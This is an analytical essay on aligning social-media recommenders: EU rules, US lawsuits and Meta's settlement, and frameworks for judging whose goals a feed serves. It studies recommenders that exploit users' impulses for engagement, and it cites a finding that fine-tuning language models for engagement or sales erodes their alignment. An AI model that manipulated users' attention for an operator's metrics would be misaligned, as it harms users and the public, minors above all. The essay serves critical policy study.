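Both proposals make the user the principal, so they have the problems of that standard. They leave open whether a recommender should be loyal to what the user wants while she enjoys an evening of videos or to what she wants later, when she regrets it. A recommender that was loyal to each student separately would still show the trending videos to everyone on the invented campus. To protect people other than the user, a recommender needs a duty to them as well.

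### Setting limits instead of weights

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) contains duties to both the public and individual users. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider recommender systems, advertising, content moderation and the way people use the service, so the system boundary is much wider than the ranking model. Platforms must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, and independent auditors check their work.

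These duties differ from a weighted sum because they let a platform keep pursuing revenue as long as it adequately reduces the risks. In the invented table, suppose a regulator requires scores of at least 70 for users and 50 for society. The engagement ranking fails with 60 and 40. The stated-preference and bridging rankings both pass, so the firm can choose the stated-preference ranking, which earns it 97 instead of 92. If the regulator raises society's minimum to 60, only the bridging ranking passes. The regulator has to defend the two minimums, but it does not have to decide how many points of revenue a point of social benefit is worth.

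Under such limits, the operator still chooses among the rankings that pass, so the system remains largely the operator's agent rather than the user's or the public's. But a ranking that breaks the limits is unacceptable however well it serves the operator. A drawback is that a firm has little reason to do more than the limits require, even where a small loss for it would bring users a large gain.

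The DSA also requires these large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. This gives users some control over their feeds, but they have to find the option and prefer it, and the law doesn't guarantee that the alternative is good. A feed of the most-liked posts in a user's country could qualify because everyone there would see the same posts, though it would still rank them by engagement. Switching feeds may also not undo some of the effects a recommender has already had, as the seven-week experiment on X suggested.

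### How the American trials ended

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, and young users have taken platforms to court instead. The Los Angeles trial at which lawyers questioned Zuckerberg about Instagram's milestones ended in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm to her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

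In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers focused their case to the jury on design features such as autoplay. This puts the design of the service inside the system boundary and the posts outside it. The boundary is hard to apply to a recommender, whose design consists largely of choosing posts, and the platforms' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the plaintiff's evidence was about the posts instead of the design.

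Negligence is also a narrower standard than alignment with users. The legal test is whether Meta and YouTube took reasonable care to avoid harming Kaley, and a dull feed that gave her nothing she wanted would pass it. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that their recommenders have to give users what they want.

New Mexico sued Meta, alleging that its platforms had become a breeding ground for child predators and that the company had not disclosed what it knew about addiction and other harms. In March 2026, a jury found Meta liable and ordered it to pay up to $375 million, TheWrap reported in *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, that is 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. Much of the case was about safety and honesty, so we can learn less from it about how a feed should rank posts.

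In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026 under their consumer protection laws. The jury was only advisory, and the judge would have made the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Just over a week after the trial began, and before any verdict, Meta settled with these states and most others. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The judge questioned the lawyers about the terms and then approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

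Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's competitors. The table draws on *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) and *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

| Term | At first | If TikTok, YouTube and Snap are bound by similar terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
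| Default night block for under-18s | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payment to the states | $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The condition makes sense if teenagers use an app partly for fear of missing out, as some students surveyed about TikTok and Instagram did, because they will miss less if the limit also applies to their friends. It also protects Meta from losing them to TikTok for the second hour. A rule for the whole market can therefore serve both Meta and its users better than the same rule for Meta alone, though its rivals would have to accept costs that Meta negotiated.

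Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block. The settlement therefore gives the decision to someone who doesn't use the teenager's feed, rather than relying on what she does or says she wants. This is a familiar way to choose a standard for children, whose judgement the law often sets aside. It doesn't help in choosing a standard for adults, who have no one in a parent's position. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and doesn't confront default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms.

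The settlement changes the recommender in one respect, by letting teenagers choose a feed that isn't personalised, but the ordinary ranking remains the default. Meta says teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the terms don't address infinite scroll, the design in which a feed never ends. The two-hour daily limit will probably affect only the heaviest users, since Instagram's internal milestone for 2026 was an average of 46 minutes a day.

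The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, welcomed the protections but complained that they don't address the reason for the design. In its *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), Katharina Kopp describes design that captures attention as "the business model working as intended". On this view, the recommender is aligned with Meta's goals, and changing individual features won't change those goals. Kopp calculates that each year's payment, about $1.7 billion for ten years, equals roughly ten days of Meta's profit. It is also less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay and Chan put at $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

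The comparison with profit is fair but incomplete. Meta must also keep to the limits under an independent auditor, and it faces thousands of other claims. If these become expensive enough, a ranking that harms teenagers will start to fail by Meta's own standard too, though one settlement is unlikely to be enough.

### European action on addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, published a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law. It said infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

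"Autopilot" closely resembles the impulsive viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The Commission therefore takes the user's reflective judgement as the standard, at least when the design makes that judgement hard to exercise, and does not treat a long session as proof that people want to continue. TikTok could reply that many people scroll for an hour happily. Their response to break reminders would help test this.

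A preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook followed in July. The Commission wants Meta to change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026). The DSA caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue, roughly the amount Meta guaranteed to the American states. But the states will receive their money over ten years, and the Commission could fine Meta again if it does not comply.

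Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that in November the Commission said the algorithm behind TikTok's "For You" feed risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, and told TikTok to change it. TikTok rejected these findings too, as "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission's demand goes further than an objection to infinite scroll, because TikTok could add a stopping point after every tenth video and still recommend the same videos.

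The February and July findings are not final, and the companies can contest them. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not fined either company over addictive design. If it confirms the February finding, TikTok may have to change infinite scroll in Europe. Meta's American settlement does not require it to change infinite scroll on Instagram.

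## Is the change of verdict only a matter of words?

American juries held Meta liable, and the European Commission told TikTok to change its feed, without deciding whether either recommender was aligned. A sceptic might conclude that the word "aligned" adds nothing. A recommender can be aligned with Meta and misaligned with Meta's users, just as Lyon is south of Paris and north of Marseille. Once each speaker says whose goals they are judging by, the two descriptions don't conflict and no verdict has changed.

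As a point of logic this is correct. We can see how much it settles by using a test from the philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which is to ban the key word and see what the two sides still disagree about. A dispute is merely verbal if the two sides would agree once they gave that word the same meaning. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may agree on every fact about Pluto. People who argue over whether Oswald killed Kennedy usually mean the same thing by "killed", so they disagree about what he did.

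Suppose our Instagram user and a Meta executive are arguing about her feed, and neither may say "aligned".

| Claim | Do they still disagree? |
| --- | --- |
| Reels increased viewing time | No |
| She asks for friends' posts and mostly gets strangers' videos | No |
| Another ranking would serve her much better and cost Meta little | Perhaps, and an experiment could help settle it |
| Meta ought to use that ranking | Probably, and no experiment could settle it alone |

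The sceptic is right about the first two claims, but the other two remain under the ban. Even after naming the party, an engineer still has to decide which ranking to make the default.

Jha and colleagues answer a similar objection about AI alignment in general. They argue that two ideals of alignment conflict when a measure that advances one sets back the other. Such ideals are like red and green, which can't both cover the whole of an object, and unlike red and square, which can describe the same object. The firm's and users' standards can conflict in this way over videos that are hard to stop watching, but not over misleading thumbnails, which neither the firm nor its users want.

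### When nobody names the party

People often call a system "aligned" without saying with whom, and others then act on that description. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "alignment with human intent". Jha and colleagues point out that the Act's discussion of audits doesn't separate the different meanings of alignment, so officials who require an alignment audit have no clear basis for choosing a method. If an auditor applied the phrase to Instagram's recommender, "human intent" could mean the intent of Meta's staff or of Instagram's users, and the recommender could pass or fail depending on which group the auditor asked.

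The same gap affects how people react to research. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that feeds ordered by users' values look very different from X's own. People can expect a misalignment and still be right to call it one, just as a tenant can expect the landlord's lawyer to work against her and be right that the lawyer does. The same reasoning applies if someone might object that X's feed isn't misaligned because it serves its owner's motives, such as profit, and nobody should have expected anything else.

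The same question applies to alignment research as a whole, which could aim to make AI good for people in general or to make it do what the companies that own it want. If a laboratory announces progress on "alignment" in the second sense, readers who assume the first will worry less than they should.

### Who is to blame when a tool obeys its owner?

Another objection is that the harm is real but "misaligned" is the wrong word for it. If Meta asks for engagement and its recommender delivers it, the tool has worked. Calling the result misalignment makes a business decision sound like a malfunction and suggests that the remedy is better engineering. It may also draw attention away from the people who made the decision.

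Courts and campaigners have mostly blamed the firms, as the Los Angeles jury did. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner as saying that "Big Tech's free rein to addict and harm children is over". Neither the jurors nor the campaigner needed a theory of the software's objective to blame the firms.

But some harms begin without anyone deciding to cause them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes systems that work as their designers intended but still diverge from what people want, need or value.

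1. Recommenders learn from behaviour, and impulsive behaviour is more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgement. They therefore learn mostly about people's impulses.
2. What the recommender shows people affects what they do next, which becomes its new training data. Small early differences can grow large.
3. Across millions of users, these loops can produce effects that no single recommendation would, such as hostility between groups.

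The second part doesn't require a sophisticated algorithm or a greedy firm. In the MusicLab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got a few early downloads moved up the list, where more people noticed them. A few songs came to dominate, although nobody had wanted a particular song to win. When the researchers ran the experiment again under identical conditions, different songs could win. Quality, measured in a group without the ranking, predicted success poorly.

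Lerman's account is less convincing about whose goals the recommender fails. The definition refers to the human goals that predictions "are intended to serve", and the examples include users' satisfaction, teenagers' mental health and political harmony. These are different standards, and an operator may have intended to serve none of them. The evidence that recommenders fail them also varies. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health, and experiments on polarisation have had mixed results.

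Even so, the idea helps to separate the question of whether a system is misaligned from the question of who is responsible. A system is misaligned if what it does differs from what some party wants, and someone is responsible if they could have closed that gap and should have. A system can be misaligned whoever is to blame, and calling it misaligned doesn't excuse them.

The answer to the second question can also change while the gap stays the same. When Facebook raised the weight on comments in 2018, it may not have foreseen that divisive posts would benefit, and functional misalignment can explain how that harm started. But once its data scientists had warned of the problem and tested an alternative, keeping the old ranking was a decision, and the people who made it were responsible for letting the harm continue.

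### Why a better predictor may not help

Lerman rejects three common remedies, all of which leave the objective unchanged: collecting more data about users, predicting their behaviour more accurately, and telling them how the ranking works.

In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of impulsive viewing, more accurate predictions can leave the user worse off. In the earlier example, viewing peaked at a moreishness of 5/6, where the user's utility was zero. Suppose that a firm with poor predictions wrongly thinks viewing peaks at 0.5 and sets its feed there. She watches six videos and gets a utility of 4. If a better model leads the firm to the true peak, she watches ten videos and her utility falls to zero.

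Jha and colleagues would call this a harm from misdirected competence rather than incompetence. The distinction matters because the remedies can be opposites. A more accurate model will help a vegetarian who is shown steak recipes because the recommender misinterpreted data from her history, but it will make things worse if the recommender has correctly learned that she can't stop watching arguments.

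Lerman's objection to more data applies mainly to records of behaviour. Survey answers are also data, and Lerman recommends collecting them. Lerman is probably right that transparency alone won't protect users, but publishing how a ranking works also informs regulators, journalists and rival firms, who may be able to act on that information.

Lerman also makes the stronger claim that adding terms to an engagement objective can't protect some values, including the stability of people's preferences. In Lerman's view, protecting these values requires limits on the feedback loops themselves. The evidence for this is thin. Adding terms for users' initial and natural preferences worked in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, though that doesn't show it would work on Instagram.

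### Can any boundary be right?

The last objection is that the freedom to choose a system boundary makes verdicts worthless. Meta could draw the boundary around its prediction model and report that the estimates are accurate, or around the whole firm and report that revenue has risen. If every boundary is allowed, an operator can always find one that makes its system look aligned. Selbst and colleagues describe a similar move, in which people redefine a problem until the solution they already have appears to solve it. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker named this move "closure by redefinition".

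Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, says that no method can establish the right boundary, and that the choice is a question of legitimacy rather than validity. But people can still examine a choice and reject it. In the 1980s Werner Ulrich developed a way to do this called boundary critique. It draws on the work of C. West Churchman, who held that a systems approach begins when you "see the world through the eyes of another".

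Boundary critique consists of twelve questions about who benefits from a system, who controls it, whose knowledge counts and what makes it legitimate. People answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. The table shows how a critic of Meta might answer five of the questions for Instagram's feed.

| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
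| Whose interests does the feed serve? | Mainly Meta's | Mainly users' |
| What is the measure of success? | Mainly engagement and revenue | Also whether users think they spent their time well |
| Who can change that measure? | Meta's executives | Executives, within legal limits |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Mainly analysts who study behaviour | Also users who answer surveys |
| Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Mainly regulators and courts, after the harm | Someone with a say before launch |

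An executive would fill in the table differently, and comparing the two versions would show where the disagreement lies. Ulrich's "boundaries" cover more than the system boundary. The question of whose interests the feed serves is about the standard, while other questions are about what the decision-maker does and does not control. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue in *Critical Systems Heuristics* that people often talk past each other because they have made different boundary choices without noticing.

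In *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, Becker gives more importance to implicit judgements, such as who can speak to an issue and what counts as valid knowledge, than to the explicit question of what is in scope. The judge in Meta's antitrust case made this kind of judgement when he trusted users' behaviour over surveys, and it affected how he understood what users want.

Asking who is affected but not involved also exposes conveniently narrow boundaries. Ulrich and Reynolds worked on a project in Guyana, where land-use schemes affect the Makushi people, many of whom have no direct part in them. Neighbours who become targets of political hostility are in a similar position with respect to X. An evaluator can still judge an effect on them acceptable, but has to give a reason instead of leaving them out.

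### How far a verdict reaches

The boundary someone chooses also limits what they can claim. Meta can examine only its model and say that it predicts replies accurately. To say that Instagram is good for teenagers' sleep, Meta has to examine notifications and when teenagers use the app. In his one-sentence summary of the method, Ulrich advises people to limit their claims to the context they have considered.

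This is also why the framing trap matters beyond COMPAS. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames. The algorithmic frame covers how well a model's outputs fit its inputs, the data frame adds the choice of inputs and labels, and the sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the model. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element in the frame, and saying which parts an evaluation covered.

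An invented example shows why. Suppose Meta guarantees that at most 5% of the posts in a feed are hostile. But a third of the posts that people read reach them through notifications, and 20% of those are hostile. The share of hostile posts that people read could then be as high as

(2/3 × 5%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 10%.

The guarantee holds for the feed, but anyone who applies it to the whole app will be wrong by a factor of two.

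The objector is right that almost any system is aligned under some boundary and some standard. But a verdict that depends on a narrow boundary supports only a narrow claim, and a critic can ask whether that claim answers the question at issue and takes into account the people affected. Boundary critique can't force a firm to listen. Ulrich admits that some parties won't take part as long as acting responsibly costs them more than doing nothing, and that costs may be the only argument that persuades them.

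### Four remedies for one feed

In the invented feed from earlier, the stranger's angry post scored 0.56 and ranked above the friend's photo, which scored 0.40, although the user might have preferred the photo. The right fix depends on where the fault is.

| What is inside the boundary | Possible fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prediction model | It overestimates her chance of replying | Retrain the model |
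| The model and its objective | The objective rewards the wrong thing | Change the metric |
| The firm | Staff earn more when replies rise | Change their incentives |
| The market | Rivals gain if one firm changes alone | Regulate all of them |

Retraining works if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the model gives her a 6% chance of replying to the stranger when the true figure is 3%. Correcting the error reduces the stranger's score to 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.26, and the photo goes first. If 6% was already correct, retraining would leave the order unchanged.

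In that case the operator could change the metric, for instance by adding the predicted chance that she would say she wants more posts like this one. If that chance is 70% for the photo and 20% for the angry post, and the new term has a weight of 0.5, the photo scores 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 and the angry post 0.56 + 0.10 = 0.66. Any weight above 0.32 puts the photo first.

There is some evidence that changing what a feed promotes can also help society. Stanford HAI describes an experiment with 1,380 people and a 60-post political feed, in which researchers rated posts for anti-democratic attitudes. Moving the worst posts down, or removing and replacing them, reduced partisan hostility among both Democrats and Republicans. The researchers built the feed themselves, so the result doesn't show what a firm would gain or lose by adopting such a ranking.

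Somebody also has to choose the new metric. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that some people want to avoid misinformation entirely, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it together. One rule for everyone will fail one of these groups. Platforms, communities or individual users could set the values that a feed uses to rank posts, and the paper leaves open how they should share that power.

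The new metric may not last if the ranking team's bonuses still depend on replies. Putting the photo first brings an expected 20 replies per 1,000 showings, compared with 60 for the angry post. Executives could reward the team for users' satisfaction instead, but they may hesitate if they expect to lose users to a rival with an angrier feed. A rule that binds every platform removes that reason to hesitate. Meta's settlement has a similar provision, which tightens its limits for teenagers if its rivals accept similar terms.

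A narrower boundary is sometimes more useful than the widest one. A law can't correct a mistaken probability, and it would be a slow way to change a single weight. But starting with the software and working outwards risks what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap, in which nobody asks whether the technology should be there at all. For a teenager who ought to be asleep at 2 a.m., no feed may be better than any ranking, and comparing rankings won't reveal that.

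### Groups with nobody in charge

These remedies are relatively easy to identify because Instagram has an owner. Meta's goals may be disputed, but its executives can change the objective and a court can hold the company liable. Many groups of people and AI systems have no owner. In an online market, for example, thousands of sellers might use AI to write advertisements while thousands of buyers use AI to choose between products. Each AI system would have an operator, but there may be nobody who sets a goal for the market as a whole.

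Each seller's system could be aligned with its operator while competition among sellers makes all the systems worse for the public. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a news item on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that fine-tuning language models to win engagement, sales or votes can weaken their alignment with social values, a result called "Moloch's Bargain". If only one seller stopped tuning its model, it might lose customers to the others.

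Direct alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's sense of serving an operator's goals, therefore applies to the parts of such a group but not to the whole. The group has no owner whose goals it could serve, so it can't be described as a recommender often is, as aligned with its firm and misaligned with its users. People can still judge the group by the goals of its members or of outsiders.

The model from Kierans and colleagues seems suited to this case because it can score a group that has no principal. Suppose that 100 members care fully about an area and each has one of several incompatible goals. If two goals have 50 supporters each, the chance that two members picked at random disagree is

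(2 × 50 × 50) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.51.

With four goals and 25 supporters each, the score rises to about 0.76. In large groups that divide evenly among k goals, it approaches (k − 1)/k.

But this measures disagreement rather than harm. Ten members of a book club who each insist on a different novel would score 1, the maximum. The students who used TikTok partly because they feared missing out might score close to 0, since one student's wish not to miss out needn't conflict with another's. Yet on average they would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out whether members' actions turn out well or badly for them.

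As in the recommender case, a critic still has to name the group and the standard. The case is a poorer guide to remedies, because here there is no shared model to retrain and no common metric to change. The possible remedies are mostly changes to the rules under which the members deal with one another, and perhaps to the incentives of individual operators. Ulrich asks who can change the measure of success, and here the answer may be "nobody". Individual operators would still be responsible for what their own systems do.

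It also becomes harder to say what the group should have done instead. Meta can switch to another ranking. The students could put a price on a campus without TikTok, but none of them could bring one about alone. Similarly, a market may serve people badly even though no available alternative would serve them better. Before blaming its members for that, a critic has to show that they could have reached a better arrangement, or that somebody could have given them one.
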